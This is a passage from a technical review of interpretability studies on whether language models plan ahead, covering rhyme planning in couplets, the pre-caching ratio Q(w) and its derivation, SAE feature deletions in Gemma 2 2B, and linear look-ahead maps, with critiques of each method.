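to the hidden state at a single token, where $\bar h_A$ and $\bar h_B$ are the average states at that token in lines from the two families. The token was either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and for each model and pair of families they kept the position and layer that worked best.

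In all but a few weak models, steering made the second line end in the new rhyme family about as often as the unsteered model rhymed correctly. Steering could also change the earlier words in that line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma-2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" when steered towards "-ight".

Maar and colleagues tested whether such words lead up to the rhyme by removing the first line and the last word and having the model complete what was left. If the model completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with words in "-ight" more often than it does lines from other couplets, the line favors that rhyme by itself. All the models passed this test without steering, and the steered lines favored their new rhymes to a similar degree. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is a "universal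 mechanism".

However, the test doesn't show how early the planning begins. A model that chose "light" one word in advance and wrote "golden" to prepare for it could pass. The subject of the poem could also help a model pass. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness and stars, so the steering vectors calculated from them often encode that subject too. A second line about the moon would then favor "bright" or "light" even if the model had not planned for a rhyme before the last word. Steering with a vector from lines that match in subject and differ only in sound would control for this.

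### The last word and the newline

Ma and Rui asked where in the model the rhyme is stored, using Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they first measured how well a probe could predict tokens at a similar distance in ordinary text. They sampled 1,200 passages from the Pile, let the largest model of each family continue them, and trained linear probes to predict the token $k$ places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at $k=8$ it matched the word-frequency baseline in every layer of all three models.

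In couplets, the rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average. Probes at the newline predicted it much better than expected at that distance, and better than probes at the first few words of the second line. In Gemma-3, the accuracy gap between probes at the newline and at the next position grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. Ma and Rui infer that models construct information about a later word when the form of the text requires it.

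The comparison with ordinary text favors couplets, because rhyming words come from a much smaller set than all possible tokens. The couplet probe could also learn that lines ending in "fright" tend to lead to "night", and would then need only the first word from the hidden state. The ordinary-text probes had a much harder task and little data to learn it from. For Qwen3-32B, each probe has about 780 million weights, while 1,000 training passages provide roughly 100,000 positions. The hidden state may still contain useful information about the token eight positions ahead, even though the probes failed at that distance. For example, a recipe feature could make "flour" much more likely eight tokens later without putting it among the five most likely tokens, and Ma and Rui counted a prediction as correct only if the actual token was in the top five.

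In their causal test, Ma and Rui replace one hidden state with the state from a prompt that requires a different rhyme. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends with "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. The table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the other prompt's first line when they replaced the states of all layers at one position.

| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the newline |
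|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

Replacing every layer's state at the last word is almost the same as replacing the word itself. It would work on any model that attends to "fright" when producing a rhyme, even if it does so only at the end of the line. The newline is a more informative position because it is the same in both prompts, so the model must have copied or computed any rhyme information in its state. Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to replacing the state there.

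Ma and Rui found out how this works by changing one layer at a time. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word has a strong effect in the early layers but a much weaker one from about layer 30. Replacing the state at the newline starts to work at the same depth and redirects 63% of lines at layer 33. By then, attention has carried the rhyme from the last word to the newline, so a change at the last word comes too late. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 account for about 90% of the effect, although this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts.

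Even Gemma-3-27B doesn't depend on the newline alone. When Maar and colleagues prevented later positions from attending to the newline, the model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme well, though somewhat less well than before. The same was true when they blocked the last word instead, and the model failed only when they blocked both. It seems to use the newline normally and the last word as a backup.

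### Why the studies disagree about planning

Maar and colleagues found almost the same thing as Ma and Rui about where steering works. Every model responded at the last word, but the effect at the newline was pronounced only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test. The two groups disagree about what a response at the last word means. Maar and colleagues treat it as evidence that the model represents its planned rhyme there, while Ma and Rui think the model is still using the word it has to rhyme with. Steering at the last word can't distinguish between these interpretations, so evidence that planning is universal has to come from the words in between.

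Hanna and Ameisen tested those words in Qwen-3, with mostly negative results. Given 985 first lines, the 14B model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme. Its feature circuits suggest that the rhyme has little influence on how it begins the second line. About halfway through, features that signal that the line is nearing its end become active, and attention then retrieves the sound from the end of the first line.

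Hanna and Ameisen weakened the rhyme features at the end of the first line and strengthened those of a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, and other words in the second line changed as well. To test whether those changes prepared for the new rhyme, they removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the steered model finish both. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both, so the changed words did not make the new rhyme more likely.

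| Study | What the researchers change | Where | What counts as preparing for the later word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | selected rhyme features | end of the first line | the new line leads to the new rhyme more often than the old line does |
| Maar and colleagues | an average difference between rhyme families | last word or newline | the second line alone favors its rhyme more than chance |
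| Ma and Rui | the whole hidden state | last word and newline separately | not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | features that promote the later word | positions before the next token | at least one word in between changes |

In their test of preparation, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in view and continued to steer the model while it chose the last word. That steering may be strong enough to determine the rhyme regardless of the preceding words, which would hide any help those words give. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering, which makes their test more sensitive but also lets one well-chosen adjective count as a plan. Hanna and Ameisen could also have missed relevant features, since their rule for identifying them finds only some. Running Maar and colleagues' test on the lines from Hanna and Ameisen's experiment would show whether the disagreement comes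 from the steering or from the scoring.

Planning of some kind is probably common but usually short-range. Maar and colleagues examined four couplets in Gemma-2 9B and found that two attention heads account for most of the steering effect, influencing words mainly towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen found features in larger Qwen-3 models that promote a specific word such as "night" slightly in advance and help produce phrases such as "in the night". When they activated such features during ordinary stories, larger models more often adapted the preceding words to fit. However, these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the effect was sensitive to steering strength. Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme at the start of the line, but a model can therefore also prepare the last few words for a rhyme it had not chosen by then.

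Planning also increases with model size on most of these measures. But Llama-3-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B and shows almost no effect at the newline, so architecture or training must matter too. None of the studies identifies which difference is responsible.

### Code, grammar and path-finding

Poems are unusual in having a fixed place for the planned word. Nainani and colleagues also applied their procedure to 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule, a feature was already promoting the "1" that appears eight tokens later. Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the resulting program failed its test. In other tasks, and even at other points in the same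 program, the model improvised. The sorting plan was longer than most found in couplets, though the same model improvised its rhyme, so a model's ability to plan in one kind of text is weak evidence about whether it plans in another.

In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues measured how much information the states before the output share with the state that produces each later token. In text from an artificial grammar, the shared information fell to about one-fifth of its initial value after ten tokens.

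In the other task, the model read a shuffled list of a graph's connections and had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For paths of four nodes, the states before the output carried more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. This is plausible because the node before the goal must be connected to it, and the model can look up that connection in the list.

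The graphs had two correct routes, and the states also carried information about the one that the model didn't write. In models trained on the next token alone, the states carried 7.6 times as much information about this route as about an unrelated decoy route when the routes were short. On routes of six nodes, the ratio fell to 1.45, and these models found a correct route only 60% of the time. Training on several upcoming tokens at once raised the ratio to 1.82 and the success rate to 85% on the longer routes, but slightly lowered both on short routes.

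If the model works backwards, the later node shapes the choice of the earlier one, as "accountant" shapes the choice of "an". But the study only measures association. The states before the output include those for the list of connections, so information about both routes is available from the input. The measurement can't show whether the model uses that information. Replacing the representation of a later node and checking whether the model takes a different first step would test this. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also scaled the values separately for each experiment, so the results show how quickly information declines within a task but not which task involves more planning.

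### Could a rhyme feature be a breadcrumb?

A feature can be both a breadcrumb and part of a plan. For example, a representation of "accountant" can help a model predict "an" and then the noun itself. Rhymes are harder to explain this way, because knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" doesn't obviously help much to predict that it begins with "His".

A rhyme feature at the newline may still help predict the first words of the next line. In one example from Gemma-3-27B, Maar and colleagues steered the rhyme from "-ee" to "-ight". After the second line's first word, "Now", the model's most likely next word changed from "it" to "all", but the overall change in probabilities was small compared with the change at the comma later in the line. If lines by human poets show a similar pattern, the feature would slightly improve the prediction of the first words, and next-token losses could favor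 it at the newline. The sound of the first line's last word might be useful in neither way. A model could compute the sound of every word simply because it needs the sound at the ends of lines, which would be circuit sharing.

An experiment on a trained model can at least establish what the rhyme feature does. One could replace the feature at the newline with one for a different rhyme and measure the effect on each part of the second line separately.

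| Role of the rhyme feature at the newline | First word | Words in the middle | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| It helps with the next word, and the model reuses it for the rhyme | changes | may change | changes |
| It stores the sound until the end of the line | no change | no change | changes |
| It guides the line towards the rhyme | may change | change to suit the new rhyme | changes |

A second swap would distinguish reuse from guidance more clearly. The model would read the new rhyme while it writes the middle of the line and the original rhyme when it chooses the last word. If the middle words guide the line towards a rhyme, they should favor the new one, and a reader who saw only those words should expect that rhyme. If the model uses the feature only at the end of the line, the middle words should favor neither rhyme, and the last word should fit the original.

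Neither swap can show why the feature developed, because a feature that developed through later losses may also help predict the next word. To find out, one would have to train two models on couplets, one normally and one myopically, and repeat the swap at the newline in both. If the swap redirects the rhyme in both models, next-token losses are enough to produce the feature, either directly or through circuit sharing. If it works only in the normally trained model, the feature at the newline depends on pre-caching. This test requires that the normally trained model rely on the newline for its rhyme. Probes find rhyme information there even in the smallest Gemma-3 model, but among the open models tested so far, only Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3-27B respond strongly to changes at that position.

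## Measuring whether a feature serves the next token or later ones

Most large language models are too expensive to retrain, so Rofin and colleagues also developed a measure that requires only the trained model. They delete a feature at one position, then compare the change in the next prediction with the change in later ones.

Suppose they delete feature $w$ at position $i$. Let $P_j$ be the model's prediction at position $j$ before the deletion, $P'_j$ its prediction afterwards, and $d_j = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_j\,\|\,P'_j)$ the size of the change. The pre-caching ratio is

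$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i} d_j}{d_i} .$$

Take two invented features:

| Feature | Change in the next prediction | Total change in later predictions | Q(w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |

Feature A matters mostly for the next token and feature B mostly for later ones. Because Q is a ratio, a feature with a lower Q can still have a larger effect on later tokens. For example, a feature with an immediate effect of 0.40 and a later total of 0.30 has a Q of only 0.75, but it changes later predictions more than B does.

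The text stays the same before and after the deletion, so the change can reach later predictions only through attention. If deleting a feature made the model prefer "a" to "an", the article's effect on the noun wouldn't count. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, describe one route through attention: an active feature can alter a position's key, and so change how strongly later positions attend to that position. In the Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models they studied, features took part in attention most in the middle layers. There is no attention after the last layer, so every feature there would have a Q of zero. A value of Q therefore applies only to the layer where it was measured.

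### Deriving the ratio from training influence

Rofin and colleagues prove that Q(w) approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence. They imagine a model whose weights produce the final model's hidden state with the feature removed, and calculate how strongly each part of the gradient would restore the feature.

Let $h$ be the hidden state and $J$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the weights, with one row for each entry of $h$ and one column for each weight. Let $g_{\text{next}}$ be the gradient of the next token's loss with respect to $h$, and $g_{\text{later}}$ the gradient of all later losses. Both parts of the weight gradient pass through $h$, so the chain rule gives

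$$\text{direct} = J^{\top} g_{\text{next}}, \qquad \text{pre-cached} = J^{\top} g_{\text{later}} .$$

The gradient of the feature mismatch is $\Delta\, J^{\top} w$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in the feature's strength between the two models. Influence is the inner product of this gradient with each part:

$$I_{\text{direct}} = \Delta\, w^{\top} K g_{\text{next}}, \qquad I_{\text{pre-cached}} = \Delta\, w^{\top} K g_{\text{later}}, \qquad K = JJ^{\top} .$$

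The next step in the proof treats $K$ as a number, replacing $\Delta\, w^{\top} K g$ with $K\,\langle \Delta w, g\rangle$ so that $K$ cancels in the ratio. But $K$ is a matrix with a row and a column for every entry of the hidden state. It describes how an update meant to move the hidden state in one direction also moves it in others, because the same weights produce all the hidden state's entries.

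This can change the answer. Take a hidden state with two entries, and let

$$w = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad K = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad g_{\text{next}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.1\\0.4\end{pmatrix}, \quad g_{\text{later}} = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\-0.2\end{pmatrix} .$$

Without $K$, the inner products with $w$ are 0.1 for the next token and 0.2 for later ones, so the ratio of later to next is 2. With $K$, they are 0.3 and 0.1, and the ratio is one third. The simplified formula would classify the feature as mainly pre-cached even though later losses contribute much less than the next token's loss.

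$K$ cancels from the ratio for any two gradients only if $w$ is an eigenvector of $K$, meaning that $Kw = \kappa w$ for some non-zero number $\kappa$. Both influences then contain the same factor $\kappa$. If $K$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, this holds for every feature. When $w$ is not an eigenvector, the ratio can still be correct, but only if the extra terms happen to change both influences in the same proportion.

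$K$ has the simple form in one theoretical case. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that, for fully connected networks with random starting weights, the corresponding matrix for the outputs approaches a multiple of the identity as the hidden layers become infinitely wide, and stays that way during training. In networks of finite width, the matrix depends on the weights and changes with them. Gemma has layers of finite width and uses attention, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

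The approximation may still be reasonable for some features. In a standard transformer, if the last feed-forward network before $h$ adds $Va$ to $h$, the weights in $V$ contribute exactly $\lVert a\rVert^2$ times the identity to $K$. Weights in earlier layers generally contribute terms of other forms, and an optimizer such as Adam, which scales each weight's update separately, changes even the contribution from $V$. Comparing Q with the exact ratio of influences would show how much the approximation matters. Rofin and colleagues could calculate both in their small models, but they don't report the comparison.

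The proof then uses a first-order approximation, which estimates the rise in the loss by multiplying the size of the deletion by the slope of the loss at the altered hidden state. But a loss is curved near its minimum. If deleting a feature of strength $s$ raises the loss by $0.1s^2$, then at $s=1$ the true rise is 0.1, while the slope is 0.2, so the estimate is twice the true rise. This factor of two cancels in the ratio if both losses have the same quadratic shape. It may not cancel for large deletions, such as those in the Gemma experiment, which deletes each feature where it is most active.

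Finally, the proof assumes that the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token, in which case the expected rise in the loss equals the KL divergence. Real models make mistakes, and deleting a feature sometimes lowers the loss. In the earlier example, the deletion moves "York" from 0.9 and "Jersey" from 0.1 to 0.5 each. The divergence is 0.37 whether this change helps or hurts. If each word is actually correct half the time, the deletion lowers the expected loss by 0.51.

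When a pre-cached feature harms the next prediction, the direct influence on that feature is negative. KL divergence is never negative, so Q would count that harm as a contribution to the next token. Q measures how much predictions depend on a feature, which may differ from how much they benefit from it.

### Deleting features from Gemma 2 2B

Rofin and colleagues calculated Q for an SAE with 16,384 features, trained on the hidden states after layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They took each feature's most strongly activating texts from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE features. They removed near-duplicates and ended each text ten tokens after the feature's peak activation. They then deleted the feature at the peak, calculated Q for each text and averaged the results.

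The ten-token window excludes any longer-range use. An induction head may use the feature "the previous token was K" fifty tokens later, when "K" returns, and such a feature could have a low Q because the window ended before then. Q also depends on the window's length, because it uses the sum of the later changes. A feature with the same effect on every prediction would have a Q of about 10 with this window and about 100 with a window of a hundred tokens.

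What the experiment deleted is also unclear. Rofin and colleagues' main text describes subtracting the part of the hidden state that lies along the feature, but their appendix describes passing the hidden state through the SAE, setting the feature to zero and replacing the original hidden state with the SAE's output. Liu and Deng explain that setting a feature to zero subtracts its direction multiplied by its activation, if everything else stays fixed. But an SAE's output also lacks whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. Unless the comparison run used the SAE's output too, every $d_j$ includes the effect of that error. If the error added 0.05 to both the immediate and the later change, feature B's ratio would fall from 20 to about 4, while A's would rise from 0.25 to 0.33.

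Rofin and colleagues dropped features whose total effect on all the predictions, averaged over texts, was below 0.05. This left 14,565 features, or 89%, with ratios from 0.002 to 13,710.8. The table gives examples from both ends and the middle of this range, with shortened versions of their automatic descriptions on Neuronpedia.

| Q(w) | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets |
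| 0.006 | French pronouns |
| 0.011 | the article "An" |
| 0.013 | compiler directives and warnings in code |
| 0.227 | events or gatherings |
| 0.663 | poverty and marginalized communities |
| 756.9 | colons and other punctuation |
| 1,853.5 | software licences and permissions |
| 3,308.5 | code structure and control flow |
| 13,710.8 | class and method definitions |

Some of these values make intuitive sense. The article "An" mainly restricts the next word, while a class definition affects many of the lines that follow. But we can't confirm this interpretation from the descriptions, because a language model wrote them from the texts on which each feature is active. Liu and Deng point out that such a description doesn't specify what would change in the model's computation without the feature.

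### When the immediate effect is almost zero

The highest ratios are so large because their denominators, the immediate effects, are tiny. For the feature with a Q of 13,710.8, even a later total of 5 would imply an immediate effect below 0.0004 if the ratio came from a single text. The 0.05 filter doesn't prevent this because it applies to the sum of the immediate and later effects, so a feature can pass with an immediate effect of almost zero.

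Averaging Q across texts makes the problem worse. Suppose a feature's later effects total 0.1 in each of five texts. Its immediate effect is 0.2 in four of them, which gives a Q of 0.5, and 0.00002 in the fifth, which gives a Q of 5,000. The average Q is about 1,000, which would rank the feature among the ten or so highest in the study. Dividing the sum of the later effects by the sum of the immediate effects gives 0.62 instead. The median Q would be similarly stable.

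When the model is almost certain what comes next, deleting a feature that helps predict the next token can have only a tiny immediate effect. Suppose the deletion lowers the right token's probability from 0.9999 to 0.999. The chance of a wrong token rises tenfold, but the divergence is only about 0.0007. With a later total of 0.20, Q would be about 300.

Other parts of the model may also compensate for a deletion. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed a layer's contribution, later layers partly compensated, which made the total effect much smaller. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for individual attention heads across several models, though the compensation was incomplete and noisy. If SAE features behave similarly, a deletion that would have changed the next prediction by 0.10 might change it by only 0.01. With a later total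 of 0.20, Q would then be 20 instead of 2. Compensation at later positions would lower Q.

### Code and structure at both ends

Rofin and colleagues noticed that many of the features with extreme ratios concern programming or the structure of text, and tested whether this holds across the whole set. They gave each feature's description to GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and asked whether the feature was related to code, programming languages or mathematics, and whether it was related to syntax or text structure. They counted a feature as formal if either answer was yes.

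They then fitted a log-normal distribution to each group, which treats the logarithm of Q as normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. They estimated $\sigma$ as $1.63 \pm 0.03$ for formal features and $1.23 \pm 0.02$ for the rest (95% confidence intervals). Two standard deviations are a factor of about 26 above or below the median for formal features and about 12 for the others, so formal features are more common in both tails.

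The log-normal distribution fits most of the features better than it fits the extremes. Even if the median formal feature had a Q of 1, the largest ratio would be almost six standard deviations above that median. Under a log-normal distribution, fewer than one feature in a hundred million should be that high. This is another reason to suspect that near-zero denominators produced the highest values.

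Rofin and colleagues suggest that models need pre-caching for tasks that resemble formal computation, such as parsing code into a tree. The upper tail fits this suggestion, but $\sigma$ measures only the spread, and formal features are also overrepresented among those with the lowest ratios, where nearly all the effect is on the next token. A comparison of the two groups' medians would be needed to show that formal features generally depend more on pre-caching, and Rofin and colleagues don't report one.

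The predictability of code could produce the same pattern without any special role for pre-caching. A model can predict many tokens in code almost with certainty, such as closing brackets and repeated names. If such a token comes right after the feature's peak, the denominator is tiny and Q is high. If the next token is uncertain but the following ten are nearly fixed, the later changes are tiny and Q is low. Ordinary prose has fewer such tokens, so its features would show less extreme ratios.

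A control that Liu and Deng used for another purpose could show how much of the spread in Q comes from the texts. When they deleted a feature that promotes a particular token, they also deleted a second feature, matched to it in size and active at the same position, that promotes no coherent group of tokens. Deleting the first feature changed the token's score more in 88 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the model and layer. One could calculate Q for the matched features in the same way. If an unrelated feature at the same position in a program also had an extreme ratio, the ratio would be due to the text.

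Rofin and colleagues call the formal features evidence about "formal reasoning", but the features' labels cover much more than that. Features for colons or for the article "An" could count as syntax. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives a reason for caution from the same model. It used a language model to help analyze 40 candidate reasoning features from an SAE of the same size at layer 13, all of which did more than respond to particular tokens. None was a genuine reasoning feature, and they instead tracked things such as formal sentence structure, procedural phrases and the vocabulary of a field.

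### The steering check

To test the link with code without relying on descriptions, Rofin and colleagues strengthened each feature by adding ten times its direction to Gemma's hidden state at every position. With each feature strengthened, Gemma wrote 64 samples of 20 tokens without a prompt. They counted the punctuation marks in each sample and used Llama 3.1 8B to judge whether the sample was code.

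Strengthening features with a high Q led to more code and more punctuation than average. Strengthening features with a low Q had no such effect, even though many of their descriptions also mention code. Rofin and colleagues also split the features at the median for each measure and fitted the spread of Q again.

| Output when the feature is strengthened | $\sigma$ above the median | $\sigma$ below the median |
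|---|---|---|
| Samples of code | 1.479 ± 0.030 | 1.428 ± 0.020 |
| Punctuation marks | 1.519 ± 0.025 | 1.351 ± 0.022 |

The difference for code is very small, and the two confidence intervals almost touch. The difference for punctuation is clearer but still less than half the difference between features with formal descriptions and those with other descriptions.

Steering supports the claim that high-Q features are involved in producing code. It can't show that the model uses them mainly to prepare for later tokens, because the experimenters strengthened them at every position. Each new token could depend on the feature at its own position, on the feature at earlier ones, or on both. Strengthening a feature would lead to more punctuation whether the feature promotes semicolons directly or stores information about a loop for several tokens.

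### A high ratio without pre-caching

Rofin and colleagues state that Q describes only the region around the final model, not the whole of training. For example, a feature might develop early in training because it helps predict the next token. If a more specific feature later takes over that role, deleting the older feature would mainly affect predictions of later tokens. The older feature would then have a high Q even though it arose through direct learning.

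A feature that comes from circuit sharing can also have a high ratio. Early in the Majority task, deleting the feature for the leading token should barely change a well-trained model's next prediction. If attention in the second half reads the feature from those early positions, its ratio there would be very high, even though sharing alone can produce the feature.

More fundamentally, a high Q doesn't rule out a breadcrumb, because a breadcrumb, as Wu and colleagues define it, also affects later predictions. Suppose deleting the recipe feature changes the next prediction by 0.05 and each of the nine after it by 0.02. The later changes total 0.18, so Q is 0.18/0.05 = 3.6, but the feature can still be a breadcrumb.

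No particular value of Q therefore separates breadcrumbs from features that need later losses to exist. Researchers could use small models to test how closely Q matches this distinction. They would calculate Q for the features of a normally trained model and check whether probes still find the same properties in a myopically trained one. If most of the high-Q features disappeared and most of the low-Q ones remained, Q would be a useful guide to pre-caching in models too large to retrain.

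## Linear look-ahead maps, subspace angles and the case for breadcrumbs

Rofin and colleagues also used Q(w) to investigate where look-ahead comes from. If hidden states reveal later tokens because models store information for later use, features with a high Q(w) should be the most useful for predicting those tokens. They trained linear maps to predict later tokens from Gemma 2 2B's hidden states, then measured how closely each SAE feature lines up with the directions the maps use. Features with a high Q(w) tended to line up less well. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence that look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs rather than implicit planning.

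### Training a map to a later token

A look-ahead map is a matrix $W_t$ that turns the hidden state at position $i$ into a prediction of a later token,

$$\hat x_{i+t+1} = D(W_t h_i) .$$

Here $D$ is Gemma's own output layer, and training adjusts only $W_t$. A map with $t=0$ would predict the next token. The map with $t=1$ predicts the token after that, so from the state at "in" it predicts "York". Rofin and colleagues trained their maps on part of the Pile and report results for up to five tokens ahead. Gemma 2 2B's hidden states have 2,304 entries, so each map has about 5.3 million weights.

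The method resembles the linear method in *Future Lens*, but the training target differs. Pal and colleagues trained their matrix to reproduce the whole last-layer state at the later position, including parts that hardly affect the prediction. Rofin and colleagues trained theirs only to give a high probability to the token that actually appears. This training does little to make the map read from directions that don't help predict that token.

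They don't report how accurate the maps are, though. If a map is barely more accurate than guessing common tokens, the directions it reads from are weak evidence about look-ahead. This matters most at longer distances, because Ma and Rui found that linear probes on ordinary text steadily lose accuracy as the target gets further away.

### From a map to an angle

The next step is to find out which directions a map reads from. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of simple operations,

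$$W_t = U\Sigma V^{\top} = \sum_{m=1}^{d} \sigma_m\, u_m v_m^{\top} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state. Each operation measures how far the hidden state extends along an input direction $v_m$, multiplies the result by the singular value $\sigma_m$, and adds that much of the output direction $u_m$. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and the singular values run from largest to smallest. A direction with a large singular value therefore has a strong effect on the map's output.

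Rofin and colleagues keep the first $r$ input directions, which together span a subspace, and project each feature's direction $e$ onto it. If $V_r$ is the matrix with those $r$ directions as its columns, the cosine of the angle between the feature and the subspace is

$$\cos A_r(e) = \frac{\lVert V_r^{\top} e\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert} .$$

It is 1 if the feature lies entirely within the subspace and 0 if it is perpendicular to it.

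For example, take a hidden state with three entries, a map whose input directions are the three coordinate axes in order, and a feature with unit direction $(1, 2, 2)/3$.

| Directions kept | Part of the feature that remains | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1, 0, 0)/3$ | 0.333 |
| 2 | $(1, 2, 0)/3$ | 0.745 |
| 3 | $(1, 2, 2)/3$ | 1 |

The cosine can only rise as $r$ increases, and it reaches 1 for every feature when the subspace includes all directions. Its value therefore means little without a comparison. A random direction has an average squared cosine of $r/d$ with any $r$-dimensional subspace, so its typical cosine is about $\sqrt{r/d}$. For Gemma 2 2B this gives:

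| Directions kept | Share of all directions | Typical cosine of a random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.02 |
| 23 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 230 | 10% | 0.32 |
| 576 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 1,152 | 50% | 0.71 |
| 2,304 | 100% | 1 |

A cosine of 0.5 would be far above chance for a subspace spanned by 23 directions, but it is about what chance would give for one spanned by 576. Chance cosines also vary little in such a large space. With the 576-direction subspace, about 95% of random directions have a cosine between 0.475 and 0.525.

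In a related study, *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained maps to predict the next token from each layer of eight models, then compared the maps' main input directions. Keeping more directions captured more of each map and made the results less noisy, but it also made the layers look increasingly alike. They settled on 5 to 15% of the directions. Rofin and colleagues avoid this choice by repeating their calculation for every $r$ from 1 to $d$.

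### A negative correlation of unstated size

For each map and each $r$, Rofin and colleagues then calculate the correlation between Q(w) and the cosine across all 14,565 features. Their main measure is the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the values. It works like this for four invented features:

| Feature | Q(w) | Rank of Q(w) | Cosine | Rank of cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 4 |
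| G | 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 2 |
| H | 3 | 3 | 0.58 | 3 |
| K | 200 | 4 | 0.40 | 1 |

The ranks differ by 3, 0, 0 and 3, and the squares of these differences add up to 18. With $n = 4$ features, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{108}{60} = -0.8 .$$

The result would be the same if feature K had a Q(w) of 13,000 instead of 200. This insensitivity is a sensible choice, because Q(w) can become enormous when immediate effects are near zero.

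Rofin and colleagues found a negative correlation for all the look-ahead maps. They plot the values but state only the sign in their text. The size matters because, if the features were independent, even a correlation of −0.02 across 14,565 of them would be statistically distinguishable from zero, yet it would account for only 0.04% of the variation in ranks. The maps for different distances also aren't independent tests, because they use the same features and the same values of Q(w), and they may read from similar directions.

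The study also plots Pearson correlations, which use the actual values instead of the ranks. These are much less reliable here because a Pearson correlation depends on squared distances from the average, and the highest Q(w) alone accounts for about 71% of the sum of squares of the ten highest. The result would therefore depend heavily on the directions of a few code features.

### The argument and its two conclusions

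Rofin and colleagues' reasoning has five steps:

1. A high Q(w) identifies a feature as pre-cached.
2. If a feature's direction makes a small angle with a map's main input directions, the feature is useful for look-ahead.
3. Because Q(w) and the cosine are negatively correlated, look-ahead relies less on pre-cached features than on direct ones.
4. Look-ahead therefore arises because predictions at different positions need similar features.
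5. It therefore doesn't arise from implicit planning.

These steps lead to a modest conclusion and a much stronger one. The modest conclusion is that pre-caching and look-ahead are separate phenomena. It needs only the first three steps, and even a correlation near zero would support it, because the correlation should be clearly positive if pre-caching were the main source of look-ahead. Two examples support it independently. An induction head relies on a pre-cached feature that predicts no particular later token, and a model that continues 0, 2, 4, 6 shows look-ahead without any pre-caching.

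The strong conclusion is that look-ahead comes from similar features and not from planning. That requires all five steps.

Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the argument from angles. Monea and colleagues view look-ahead differently and describe the evidence from *Future Lens* as consistent with pre-caching, but they don't address that argument. The objections below are therefore inferences from the method and from other experiments, except where a named source makes them.

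### Predictable text affects both measurements

A high Q(w) doesn't prove that a feature couldn't have developed without later losses. The correlation has a further problem, because both Q(w) and what a look-ahead map can learn depend on how predictable the text is.

Q(w) tends to be low where the next token is uncertain but the tokens after it are nearly fixed, for example when any of several names could fill a gap in a standard line of code. A look-ahead map could gain a lot from using features active there, because the later tokens are easy to predict in advance.

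Q(w) tends to be high where the next token is certain but the text after it could be anything, and a map could predict little from the active features there. Having many features of both kinds would produce a negative correlation even if they had all developed in the same way.

On the other hand, easily predicted tokens often occur together. Pal and colleagues' learned prompt recovered the token after next much more often when GPT-J was confident about the next one. High confidence also shrinks the immediate effect of a deletion, so it tends to raise Q(w) where look-ahead is easiest. This would push the correlation upwards, which would make a negative result more impressive. Only comparing features from equally predictable texts could show which effect is larger.

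### Reading from a direction and using a feature

Rofin and colleagues reason that if a direction carries information crucial for predicting a later token, the map will learn to read from it. That seems right, but the cosine leaves out much of what determines a feature's contribution.

First, it ignores the singular values of the directions it keeps. Suppose the map in the three-dimensional example has singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1. It then stretches the feature $(1, 2, 2)/3$ by a factor of

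$$\lVert W_t e\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{10^2 + (2\times 1)^2 + (2\times 0.1)^2}{9}} = 3.4 .$$

Almost all of this comes from the first direction, where the cosine is only 0.333. Adding the third direction raises the cosine from 0.745 to 1 but increases the stretch by less than 0.001.

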